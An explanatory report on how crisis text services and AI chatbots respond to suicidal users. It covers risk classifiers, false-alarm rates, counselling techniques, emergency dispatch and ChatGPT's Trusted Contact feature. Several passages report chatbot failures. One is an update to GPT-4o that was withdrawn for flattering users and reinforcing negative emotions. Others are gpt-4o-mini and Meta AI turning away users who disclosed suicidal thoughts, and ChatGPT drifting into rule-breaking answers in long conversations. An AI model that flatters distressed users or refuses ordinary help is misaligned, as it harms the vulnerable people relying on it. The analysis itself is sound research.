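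The closest published figures come from a research model that Low and colleagues built to predict which conversations would end with a call to emergency services. They trained it on 3,500 conversations and tested it on 2,358 others, 206 of which had ended in such a call. The other 2,152 were with texters who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe. The test therefore left out everyone in between, the people a counsellor would find hardest to judge, such as a person with a plan who does not intend to act soon.

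The researchers scored the model on what share of its alarms were right as it caught more of the true cases, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored about 0.52 after the first 28 messages and 0.62 on whole conversations, and its performance had roughly levelled off by 64 messages. A random ranking would score the same as the share of true cases in the test data. The paper reports that share as 9% in one place and about 22% in another, so it is unclear how far the model beat chance.

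The model's strongest predictor was language about lethal means, which contributed about 28 times as much as language about hopelessness. That gap may partly reflect the order in which counsellors ask questions. They ask about means after someone has described a plan, so by the time means come up, the counsellor has often already found serious danger. A model like this might alert a supervisor sooner, but it provides almost no evidence on whether people can be ranked by their opening message, because 28 messages is already a substantial conversation.

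### How long people wait for 988

GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) gives monthly figures from the launch of 988 in July 2022 to September 2025. The average wait for a call stayed between 31 and 39 seconds. For texts it ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes, and for chats from 27 seconds to more than four minutes. In the worst months about 18% of texters and 30% of chat users gave up before anyone answered, while in the best months almost nobody did.

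In March 2024, one of the better months, SAMHSA's performance metrics show an average wait of 52 seconds for texts and 62 seconds for chats. Only 35 of 79,931 texters abandoned the contact, compared with 4,597 chat users (8%). Texters may not be that much more patient, because a chat user can close the window, whereas someone who sends a text and puts the phone down may still count as waiting, and the counsellor then answers a person who has gone. At suicide.ca, a quarter of requests never became a conversation. Where counsellors recorded a reason, it was usually that the user did not respond at the start.

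The long waits came with surges in demand. Texts and chats rose sharply in June and July 2024. Texts rose again from June to September 2025, while conversations became longer. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that total contacts in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier. Some counsellors handle more than one conversation at once, which shortens the queue.

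988 sends each text to counsellors in the state that matches the phone's area code, even if the phone's owner has moved away. If nobody there answers within five minutes, the text goes to a national backup centre. The backup is often needed, because local centres in the typical state that offered the service answered only about 60% of texts and 55% of chats in September 2025. People who choose the Spanish-language service have no backup, because the national centres work only in English.

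Text services can avoid long waits. The Veterans Crisis Line took an average of 27 seconds to answer texts in fiscal 2025, according to Nextgov. But a chatbot that tells someone to text 988 can't predict whether the wait will be under a minute or over ten, and the person may not try again.

### Software that looks for danger in conversations

The evidence review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) describes human text services as the closest available evidence on whether text can help young people in a suicidal crisis. These services are a less exact guide to detecting risk, because a crisis counsellor already has good reason to ask about suicide. A chatbot company usually relies on a classifier, a program that scores messages or conversations for risk and flags those above a chosen threshold.

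The oldest kind of classifier counts words from a list. As Low and colleagues explain, a list that contains "suicide attempt" will miss "attempted suicide", and this method counts "sad" the same way in "not sad" and "very sad". Language models use context and can recognise words that people have misspelled to avoid detection.

Low and colleagues tested how well several methods recognised 13 kinds of problem, including suicide, in Crisis Text Line conversations. They measured how often a method gave a higher score to a conversation that involved the problem than to one that did not. Guessing would be right half the time. Gemma 7B, a small and now dated language model from Google, was right 82% of the time on average. A model that used a general-purpose word list and was trained on 4,000 conversations did equally well.

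The researchers then tried the methods on short phrases that clinicians considered typical of each problem. The word list caught 77% of them and Gemma 91%, although for one problem Gemma caught only half. Newer models would probably do better. Still, two methods with the same overall score can differ a good deal in how many obvious statements they miss, so that score alone is not enough for choosing a classifier.

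A company also has to decide how much text the classifier should be given. Checking each message separately is fast and allows the chatbot to change its next reply. But "I can't do this any more" could be about a marriage, a tax return or being alive, and only the earlier messages show which. Reading the whole conversation helps to clarify such messages and to detect when a person's messages grow darker over several days. However, this takes more computing, and the clearest evidence may come late in the conversation.

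Fiction and jokes are difficult for the same reason. A novelist may ask for a character's farewell letter, and someone leaving a dull meeting may write that they wanted to die. Context usually separates these from real danger, but it isn't fully reliable, because a person afraid to talk about themselves can present their own situation as a story. A rule that ignores everything labelled as fiction would miss that person, but treating fiction like any other message would interrupt many writers.

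Checking more often also creates more false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and each user sends 50 such messages in a week. If the errors fell at random, about 40% of these users would be flagged at least once that week. Real errors are more likely to cluster on people who write crime novels or joke about death, so fewer people would be flagged, but those people would be flagged repeatedly.

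### Why most flags can be wrong

The false alarms that make suicidal users hard to count also make it hard to act on a flag. Three quantities determine how many of a classifier's flags are right. The prevalence, *p*, is the share of people who are really in danger. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those people whom the classifier flags. The specificity, *c*, is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. The share of flags that are right is

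*p* × *s* ÷ [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)].

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among a million weekly users, that is 1,500 people. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its 11,335 flags would be correct.

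At a crisis service where a fifth of people have suicidal thoughts, about 96% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, because such thoughts are more common there than among ordinary users. A chatbot company therefore can't use test results from crisis-line data, or from a test set that is half suicidal, to predict how many false alarms to expect. The classifier would need a specificity of about 99.87% for even half its flags among ordinary users to be correct.

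Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. The mildest response is for the chatbot to ask the person directly. Nearly 10,000 people in the example would get a question they didn't need, and some would find it intrusive, but most could say no and carry on. The answers would also work as a second test. If 90% of the flagged people in danger said yes, and 1% of the others did, 92% of those who said yes would be in danger. But the two steps together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people in danger, and more if those who hide their thoughts from a classifier also deny them when asked.

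Showing a helpline number to everyone flagged also takes little effort, though users who often see it for no reason may learn to ignore it. Human review takes far more work. At ten minutes each, reviewing the flags in the example would take about 1,900 hours a week, or 47 full-time reviewers for every million users.

Passing every flagged person straight to a crisis service would be even worse. 988 received about 213,000 texts and chats in September 2025, or roughly 50,000 a week. A chatbot with a little over four million weekly users would produce that many flags a week. Almost nine in ten would be for people who were not in this kind of danger, and those flags would lengthen the queue for people who were. Sending the police based on a flag alone would mean about 10,000 mistaken visits for every million users.

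A company should therefore set different thresholds for different actions. It can set a low one for asking a question, since an unnecessary question does limited harm, and require much stronger evidence before involving anyone else. Crisis Text Line's ladder works similarly, as the service needs more answers and a second person's judgement before it calls for a rescue.

False alarms are a problem in medical emergencies too, but asking directly may help less there. A suicidal person usually knows whether they have a plan, even if they don't reveal it, whereas someone with chest pain may have no idea whether it is dangerous and may have written to the chatbot to find out. The chatbot has to ask about things the person can observe, such as when the pain began and whether they are short of breath, and then judge the urgency itself. Good performance at recognising suicidal intent would be weak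 evidence that it can do this.

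## Holding the conversation

A few questions can establish how much danger someone is in, but the rest of the conversation, often another half-hour or more, has to help them. Crisis Text Line trains its volunteers for 30 hours to do this in writing, and researchers have analysed more than a million of its conversations to find out which habits are associated with better results.

### What counsellors learn to write

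Crisis services teach a similar sequence for conversations. The *Web Chat Training Tool* from Vera House, a New York agency for survivors of domestic and sexual violence, lists five stages: build rapport, explore, identify the goal, discover next steps, and end the conversation. The Dutch helpline 113 uses an almost identical Five-Phase Model. Services borrow from the same older counselling literature, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the order works.

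The counsellor starts by reflecting, which means restating the person's message in slightly different words. This shows the person that someone has read the message and lets them correct any misunderstanding. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026) treats this kind of connection as necessary for everything that follows. People who don't trust the counsellor have little reason to answer honestly about suicide or to work on a plan.

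A student might text, "failed again. mum paid for the tutor and she finds out tomorrow. i can't face it". A generic reply might be, "I'm so sorry you're going through this. That sounds really hard. Have you tried deep breathing?" This is kind, but it would fit almost any message. The table shows the parts of a more specific reply.

| Specific reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| "You failed again after your mum paid for a tutor, and tomorrow she finds out." | Shows that the counsellor read the message, and lets the student correct any mistake |
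| "It sounds like you're dreading that." | Suggests a feeling without claiming to know it |
| "When you say you can't face it, are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" | Asks directly about suicide, using the student's own words to explain why the question comes now |

The direct question gets information that a hint would not, and it shows the student that they can talk about the subject. The specific reply also makes no promise about how the mother will react, which the counsellor can't know.

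Next the counsellor asks what happened, who else is involved and what the person most wants to change tonight. When they turn to a plan, the counsellor asks what has helped before instead of telling the person what to do. The person knows which friend is awake and which room is quiet, and is more likely to take a step they thought of themselves. Crisis Text Line's counsellors may also send links to national organisations because they don't know where the texter is, as Counseling Today's *Crisis counseling via text* (2021) explains.

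Crisis Text Line's *Texting FAQs* includes a sample closing check-in, in which the texter feels calmer and the counsellor lets them go to start writing a poem. A deliberate ending gives the texter something to do after putting the phone down, and it is the counsellor's last chance to notice that the conversation hasn't worked. In about 28% of Crisis Text Line conversations, the texter stops replying before reaching this point.

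### What goes with a better conversation

Until about ten years ago, advice on crisis conversations rested mostly on small studies. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) analysed 80,885 text conversations from the service's first year. They compared the 40 counsellors whose texters most often felt better afterwards with the 40 whose texters felt better least often. Both groups dealt with similar problems, worked similar shifts and handled about two conversations at a time.

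The researchers then compared how the two groups answered nearly identical opening messages. The more successful counsellors wrote longer replies, averaging about 16 words against 12 for the less successful group. They checked their understanding in 12.6% of replies, against 4.1%, and more often asked about suicide and thanked the texter for writing. Their wording was also less like a template. Over the whole conversation, they got to the main problem sooner and spent more time solving it.

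However, texters influence what counsellors write, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Counsellors write "you're welcome" after someone thanks them, so the phrase will be more common in good conversations even if it did nothing to make them good. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, tried to remove this effect. They split the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors in half, then measured habits in one half and results in the other. They also compared counsellors only with others on the same shift, assuming that conversations within a shift reached counsellors at random.

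With these controls, a positive tone was no longer associated with better ratings. Cheerful messages had probably indicated that the texter was easier to help. Counsellors who tended to write longer messages and echo the texter's words still received better ratings, but the difference was small. A model based on such habits identified the better-rated of two counsellors 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The results also don't show that telling counsellors to write more would help, since those who write more may also read more carefully.

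The two studies seem to disagree about echoing. Althoff and colleagues found that the better counsellors' first replies shared less wording with the texter's message. But they looked only at first replies, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over whole conversations, and the two teams used different survey questions. Both findings are compatible with counsellors' training, which teaches them to respond to what matters in a message without repeating it back.

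For *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, LaForge, Teo and colleagues interviewed 39 people in Oregon aged 18 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a text service. The interviewees valued being able to text unnoticed on a bus or in a lecture, and to edit a sentence about suicide before anyone saw it. One said that a pause on the phone can sound like a sign that something is wrong, whereas a pause in texting is normal.

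They disliked getting the same conversation every time. One participant compared it to an automated customer-service chat. Another asked the counsellor not to suggest breathing exercises, which hadn't helped before, but the counsellor sent them anyway. In earlier interview studies, young people in Britain liked support that focused on them as individuals, and those in New Zealand liked the control that texting gave them. The Oregon sample was small and 85% belonged to a sexual minority, so it can't show how common these complaints are. According to the paper, nobody reported that texting had worsened their distress, but it also quotes a participant who said texting had made them feel "slightly worse" as a teenager.

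Several participants felt that counsellors had rushed them towards resources when they wanted to be understood. This seems to conflict with the finding that better counsellors reach problem-solving sooner. LaForge and colleagues suggest that good counsellors build rapport quickly rather than skipping it, as poor ones do.

Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, measure how counselors balance moving a conversation forwards with looking back at what the texter wrote. They score each phrase by how varied the messages before it are, minus how varied the replies to it are. A positive score means the phrase moves the conversation forwards. "Have you confided in anyone?" does this because it gets a narrow range of answers, such as a sister or a friend. "That sounds frustrating" looks back because it follows a narrow range of messages but can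 get almost any answer.

Counsellors tried harder to move the conversation forward as it went on, as their training recommends. When a texter might be suicidal, they did this from the start because they had to ask about risk. They did it less in the longest conversations, which may mean that these had stopped making progress. Texters were more likely to rate a conversation as helpful if the counsellor had spent more of it reflecting on what they had already said. A counsellor who only reflects may therefore get good ratings without helping the person reach a next step.

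Some replies also matter more than others. In *Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025), one language model wrote ten plausible replies at each point in a conversation. A second model then estimated, for each reply, the probability that the texter would leave early. If the ten estimates were close together, the choice of reply mattered little. If they varied widely, the researchers called the moment pivotal:

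pivotal score = variance of *P*(texter leaves early) across the possible replies.

The counsellors seem to have sensed pivotal moments, taking 102 seconds on average to reply, compared with 95 at the least pivotal points. Pivotal moments often came when texters were unsure what to do or asked for advice. The message "I already tried everything, okay?" scored low as a pivotal moment, perhaps because by then no reply was likely to change much.

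"My chest is really hurting" and "I've been planning to do this for at least a week" also scored low. The score therefore shows where wording might keep someone in the conversation, not who is in danger. The second model was right only 73% of the time, and the study can't show that a different reply would have kept anyone from leaving.

### When counsellors learned a new technique

If specific habits matter, training counsellors in a proven technique should help. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style for people torn between two courses of action. The counsellor encourages them to voice their own reasons for change, called "change talk", which is thought to strengthen their motivation. This style seems well suited to suicidal people, many of whom want both to die and to live.

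*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* reports a trial of motivational interviewing at the Dutch helpline 113. Counsellors first used the Five-Phase Model, then switched to motivational interviewing after about seven hours of workshops followed by some feedback. The urge to die fell by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale during a chat. The two methods differed by only 0.03 points, and the margin of error makes an advantage of more than about a quarter of a point for motivational interviewing unlikely. The researchers did not assign people at random, and only a small share of the helpline's users completed the second questionnaire.

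The transcripts suggest that nothing changed because the counsellors had learned to use the method, but it drew out too little change talk. About 93% of what they wrote was consistent with the method. Change talk made up only 40% (the paper's text says 48%) of the relevant statements from the people they were helping, compared with a benchmark of 78% from other settings.

The researchers suggest that the training may have been too short. They also point out that chat is slow, and that people in a suicidal crisis need time to vent before they can weigh reasons. Chats lasted about 55 minutes under either method, so any new technique had to share that time with listening, asking about risk and making a plan.

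Training can still improve results. In the earlier trial on the US Lifeline, callers became less suicidal and less hopeless with counsellors who had taken a suicide intervention course than with those who had not. But an AI company should be wary of simply instructing a chatbot to use motivational interviewing. It also has to check what the user writes next, because the Dutch counsellors would have passed a check of their replies alone.

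### Where chatbots do better and worse

Language models are good at reflecting, at least in a single reply. An experiment in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies by ChatGPT with replies by trained responders from a Toronto crisis line. The 247 raters gave ChatGPT an average of 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the responders 3.47. The gap was 0.83 points when raters didn't know who had written each reply and 0.38 when they did.

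Studies in general medicine mostly agree that AI chatbots are rated more empathetic than healthcare professionals. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pooled 13 of them and found an advantage for AI of roughly two points on a ten-point scale. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* includes a study in which patients did the rating, and they also found ChatGPT more empathetic than physicians.

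The Toronto comparison does not show that a chatbot can do a crisis counsellor's job. Its raters were bystanders reading about someone else's life, and half of the ten situations were happy ones. Only five responders took part, and they normally work by telephone. In a further comparison, ordinary people chosen for their kind replies scored as well as the responders, so crisis training gave no visible advantage on what the test measured. That training is largely about handling the next 20 messages, and the study did not test this.

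Ovsyannikova and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which recipients judged the replies. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies made people feel about equally heard.

A chatbot is more likely to go wrong when a good reply should do more than validate what the person has written. If the student with the failed exam adds, "she'd be better off without me", a counsellor can acknowledge the shame without accepting the conclusion. A chatbot that is too eager to agree might treat that conclusion as reasonable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and could reinforce negative emotions. The company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up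 and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, so training on their approval can teach a model to agree with them when it shouldn't.

Some models have had the opposite problem, withdrawing as soon as someone mentions suicide. *Between Help and Harm* reports that gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, often apologised, wrote that it couldn't provide the help the person needed and recommended a professional. This response turns someone away just after they have disclosed something difficult, without establishing whether they have a suicide plan, though a company may consider it cautious.

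The newer gpt-5-nano gave fuller replies, with helpline numbers for the person's region and simple calming techniques, and scored better. So a model can respond to suicidal thoughts without withdrawing. But some of the young adults in Oregon complained about unwanted resources and repeated breathing exercises. A reply that an evaluator considers complete may still feel generic to someone who has received it repeatedly.

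### Long conversations and people who come back

The Crisis Text Line conversations that Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil studied averaged 25 messages, while a conversation with a chatbot can run to hundreds. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke the company's safety rules.

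Long conversations would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is seriously wrong and errors occur independently. The chance of at least one such error is about 1% over a dozen replies and 63% over 1,000. As a precaution, a separate model could reread the conversation at intervals, much as a supervisor might look at it afresh.

LaForge and colleagues cite estimates that 37% to 40% of texters are repeat users. Some services limit how often a person can text, or agree a plan with them for when to make contact and what to try first. Others arrange the next contact themselves. 988 Lifeline (2025) requires its centres to follow up with people who report having had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours. The counsellor can then ask how the safety plan is going and whether the suggested resources are working, according to CrisisTalk.

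Crisis services have two reasons to manage repeated contact. Each conversation keeps a counsellor from someone else in the queue, and going over the same distress repeatedly can prolong it. A chatbot has no queue, so only the second reason applies to it.

Constant availability is a serious argument for chatbots. Suicidal thoughts can turn into an attempt within minutes, and a chatbot can answer at once. Some of the young adults in Oregon texted a crisis service because they didn't want to wake a therapist or wear out their friends. Someone in that position at three in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to.

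The case against is that an always-available chatbot can become a substitute for people who could do more. Fang, Liu and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, reported in 2025 on a four-week experiment with 981 ChatGPT users. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more emotionally and socialise less. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to more use rather than the other way round.

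OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. The monthly use that McBain and colleagues found among young people is regular, but not necessarily heavy. None of these figures measures what happens to suicidal people who write to a chatbot every night. The closest evidence comes from Crisis Text Line, whose most frequent texters had worse results, though they may have been the most unwell to begin with.

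On this evidence, cutting off a suicidal person after a set number of messages would be hard to justify. It would risk leaving them alone at the worst moment to prevent a harm that nobody has measured well. A better option is to keep the chatbot available but change how it responds when a user returns. It could ask again about suicide, ask what happened with the last plan and whether anyone else knows, and deliberately end the conversation once the person is safe for the night.

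It should also ask whether the earlier conversations helped. One of the young adults in Oregon kept texting a service she didn't find very helpful, because in a crisis she took whatever help came to mind first.

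## Bringing in another person or the emergency services

Some people need more than a conversation, such as a friend in the room or an ambulance. Crisis services first try the least intrusive step that might keep the person safe, and take a more intrusive one if it fails. The table lists the main steps from least to most intrusive.

| Step | What triggers it | Consent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
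| Giving a number | Any need the conversation can't meet | The person decides whether to use it | The number is wrong, nobody answers, or the person never calls |
| Warm handover | A need that another service can meet now | The person agrees to the connection | The other service is full, or the person leaves while waiting |
| Alerting a chosen contact | Signs of serious danger | The person chooses the contact, usually in advance | The person has chosen nobody, or the contact sees the alert too late |
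| Alerting a parent | Signs of acute distress in a minor | Parent and child link accounts in advance; the child does not approve each alert | The parent is part of the problem, or the child stops confiding |
| Active rescue | A suicide attempt under way, or imminent risk that nothing else has reduced | The counsellor asks for it but can act without it | Responders can't find the person, or they cause harm |

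Giving someone a phone number takes seconds, but the person then has to make contact without help. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in one week of 2010. In 16% of the calls, the problem was unresolved at the end or the caller declined a referral. Callers who accept a referral may still never reach anyone.

In a warm handover, staff make sure that the person reaches the next service. A caller to the Veterans Crisis Line who needs urgent care can agree to a "facility transport plan" and go to a local hospital or clinic. A staff member then checks with the facility that the caller has arrived and tells the counsellor. The line arranged 11,450 of these plans in the year to September 2025, according to the *Review of Emergency Dispatch and Facility Transport Processes* (2026) by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general.

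Friends and relatives often contact a crisis service because they are worried about someone. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* suggests that the counsellor set up a three-way conversation with the person at risk, or with that person's therapist. After checking that the relative is willing and able, the counsellor can also ask them to remove dangerous items, stay with the person until an appointment or take the person to hospital. Some relatives are not safe to involve. The policy lets a worried caller remain anonymous if revealing their identity could put someone in danger, for example where there is violence at home.

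### How often services send help

988 counsellors may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort. The person must be at imminent risk and unwilling or unable to take steps to stay safe, or must already have begun an attempt. Once those conditions apply, the *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* requires the counsellor to request help "with or without" consent. Afterwards, a supervisor and the staff involved should review whether a less invasive approach could have worked.

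Crisis Text Line reported in 2020 that it began an active rescue in only 0.82% of conversations, or for about 28 texters a day, although another calculation on the same page implies a rate about half as high. The rate is much higher among texters at imminent risk. By the service's count, counsellors de-escalated the crisis for 69% of them and requested emergency services for the rest.

The 988 Lifeline tells the public that less than 2% of its phone calls involve emergency services. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) explains where that figure comes from. Centres that reported data on this answered 1,968,317 calls between October 2019 and September 2023 and sent help on 38,759 of them, or 2.0%. Drapeau directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that administers the 988 network.

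The same centres recorded 66,209 calls from people at imminent risk. Dispatches that callers had agreed to equalled 25.3% of that number, and dispatches without agreement equalled 24.8%. In another 8.4%, responders could not find the person. These percentages are approximate because centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so some dispatches may belong to other calls. But Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) examined individual reports on 491 imminent-risk calls and found almost the same rate of dispatch without the caller's collaboration, 24.6%.

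The 2% figure includes everyone who calls about loneliness or a break-up, so it is too low for the people most likely to worry about it. Someone who tells a counsellor that they have the means to kill themselves and intend to do so soon has roughly a one in four chance of a visit they did not agree to.

The chance that help is sent also depends on who answers. In a 2007 sample of four centres that Drapeau cites, one sent help on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Their callers may have differed, but a gap this wide suggests that the centres also had different thresholds for sending help. Drapeau acknowledges that the Lifeline's definition of imminent risk leaves a lot to the counsellor's judgement, partly because it refers to a "very short time frame" without specifying one.

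Sending help also requires a location. A texter who agrees to a visit can give an address. Otherwise, a Crisis Text Line supervisor uses the texter's phone number and carrier to contact a local centre for 911, the US emergency number, and works with responders to find the person while the counsellor keeps texting. 988 counsellors can't locate callers the way 911 operators can, according to the Vermont Department of Mental Health's *988 Emergency Response to Imminent Risk*. In Drapeau's data, responders failed to find the person in about one dispatch in seven. Those dispatches all followed phone calls, and a web chat doesn't automatically come with a phone number.

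### What inspectors found at the Veterans Crisis Line

The Veterans Crisis Line arranged 60,551 emergency dispatches in the year to September 2025, or about 166 a day. A counsellor who wants to send help passes the request to a social service assistant, who contacts local emergency services and follows the case until it ends. In April 2025 someone complained to the inspector general that this process was inefficient and could delay help.

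VA OIG agreed that the arrangement was inefficient. Anyone contacting the line reached the first free counsellor, wherever that person worked, but the counsellor's request for a dispatch went only to assistants on the same team, so one team could have many emergencies while another had few. The arrangement dated from when staff worked at three sites and had made no sense since early 2020, when they all began working remotely. Managers started a project to merge the teams in April 2024 and completed the merger in January 2026, while the inspection was still under way.

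A second problem remained because managers set the number of assistants as a fixed ratio to the number of counsellors. At weekends, counsellors' work falls by more than the number of dispatches and transport plans, so there are too few assistants. The inspectors calculated that counsellors' workload explained only about 27% of the variation in assistants' workload, and recommended that managers consider using data on the assistants' own work. They also found that managers had not responded to assistants' concerns about how the work was organised.

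Neither managers nor assistants knew of any delay or harm to a caller, but that is only weak evidence that there was none, because the inspectors relied on interviews and workload data. An AI company that has people review alerts could easily make the same staffing mistake. Serious alerts won't necessarily rise and fall with overall traffic, so the company needs to forecast them separately when scheduling reviewers, especially for nights and weekends.

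### The dispute over rescue without consent

The case for acting without consent is strongest when someone has already begun an attempt. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened to calls to an earlier US network and heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was in progress. Drapeau recounts that counsellors sent help in only six of them. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor did not try to arrange a rescue. The Lifeline wrote its guidelines on imminent risk in response to these findings. By 2012, counsellors at eight centres sent emergency services in 77% of attempts in progress, more often without the caller's cooperation than with it.

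988 Lifeline (2024) argues that because its main purpose is to prevent suicide, it has to work with emergency services when a person has acted on suicidal thoughts or is about to. Someone who is losing consciousness can't consent to help. Suicidal feelings can also change within hours, and a person who refuses an ambulance may be glad the next day that one came.

Opponents point to the harm that can follow a dispatch. *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024) drew on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises. Its funders included Trans Lifeline, a hotline for transgender people. Participants who had experienced a dispatch described police violence, forced hospital treatment and sexual assault. Some reported losing a job or having stronger suicidal thoughts afterwards.

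Participants also said the possibility of a dispatch affected what they told counsellors. One called it a threat "behind the conversation that makes it really hard to be vulnerable". Another lives with long-term suicidal thoughts and contacts hotlines "to prevent it from becoming dangerous", but found that counsellors went on alert at the word "suicide". Some participants avoided hotlines altogether.

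The researchers want to end the practice, and their sample can't show how often dispatches go wrong. But it is good evidence that some do, and that people withhold information as a result. The worry is common. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital.

Leigh and colleagues also argue that 988 understates how often it sends help, but their evidence for this is weaker. They cite state figures in which an average of 3.6% of crisis calls led to a police dispatch. Those figures include hotlines outside the 988 network, and a few states with high rates pull the average up. The median was 2.0%. The researchers apply a 2% rate to the 10 million contacts 988 had in its first two years, and estimate that it arranged more than 200,000 interventions. Many of those people will have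 agreed to the help. In Drapeau's data, about 0.8% of calls led to a dispatch without the person's agreement. At that rate, the number of interventions without agreement would be nearer 80,000.

Their criticism of secrecy is better supported. They asked SAMHSA for dispatch figures in July 2022. The agency acknowledged the request two years later and sent nothing about dispatches.

They also argue that suicide risk assessments have predicted later suicides little better than chance. This matters a great deal when a counsellor has to guess whether someone with a plan will act on it, but much less when the person has already acted and the counsellor has to recognise an emergency in progress. Rescue without consent is easiest to defend when the person has already acted. The differences between centres suggest that some people who have a plan but have not acted get a police visit that another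 centre would have avoided.

Better outcome data might narrow the disagreement. The studies that Drapeau reviews record whether counsellors sent help, but not how people fared in the following months. Call records also can't show how many suicidal people stay silent because they fear that someone will be sent to them.

The 988 Lifeline no longer uses the term "active rescue" in its policy, but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the revised policy was "not that different" in practice. Telling people at the start of every contact that the service may send emergency responders, as Leigh and colleagues recommend, would be a bigger change. Some people would leave, but those who stayed would know what they were agreeing to. Services can also send a mobile crisis team of mental health workers to the person, though not every area has one.

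### What chatbots do now

For most users, a chatbot can bring in another person only by suggesting a number to contact, and some chatbots have got this wrong. *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* (Hart, The Verge, December 2025) describes what happened when Hart, who was in London, told several chatbots about thoughts of self-harm and asked for a crisis line. ChatGPT and Gemini gave suitable British numbers straight away. Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek gave US lines, and some of these chatbots also gave a few international numbers or asked for a location.

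Meta AI refused to answer. When Hart took out the mention of self-harm, it gave numbers for Florida. Meta blamed a technical error and fixed it. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a study in which most chatbots gave US numbers unless researchers told them where the user was. Futurism found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave some helpline numbers with the wrong number of digits.

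Hart's test used one request in one city, and companies have since released newer models, so it isn't a guide to which chatbot is best today. But it shows that this error is avoidable. Meta's and Anthropic's chatbots could work out Hart's location when asked, yet they had not used it to choose a helpline. A company can look up the user's country, or have the chatbot ask for it, before giving a number. It can also take the number from a list that staff keep up to date rather than rely on the model's memory.

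When the user's location is unknown, the chatbot can link to a directory. The International Association for Suicide Prevention lists helplines by country, and Befrienders Worldwide has a network of helplines in 48 countries. Grok, xAI's chatbot, sent Hart to the association. A directory covers many countries, but a distressed person then has to search another page, so it is best kept as a fallback. Ashleigh Golden, a clinician whom Hart interviewed, recommended a few clickable local options, with a choice of text, phone or chat.

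ChatGPT can also alert a person the user has chosen. OpenAI began to introduce this feature in May 2026 and describes it in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects that the user may be in serious danger of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to do this within an hour.

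If the reviewers agree that there is a serious concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in. Leaving out details and transcripts of the chat protects the user's privacy but gives the contact little information. A friend who gets this message and can't reach the user may well call the police. In a study that Drapeau cites, emergency services became involved in 58% of cases where a third party contacted the Lifeline about someone at imminent risk. An alert meant as a gentler option could therefore lead to the police visit that the user feared.

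Few people may know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) says that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about it, though they used ChatGPT. A colleague then opened a new account and wasn't told about it while setting it up. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work by voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when someone types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

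A suggestion to add a contact may come too late if it is made during a crisis, because the contact still has to accept the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. People in peer support groups for suicidal thoughts had asked for something similar, a contact they could set up while thinking clearly. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman was less sure that the feature would reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden.

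The woman mentioned earlier told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. Her family found out months after her death, when her best friend looked through her laptop and discovered nearly 1,800 pages of conversations (Chatterjee, 2026). An alert might have reached one of these people in time, but she would first have had to choose someone to receive it from among the people she was hiding her thoughts from.

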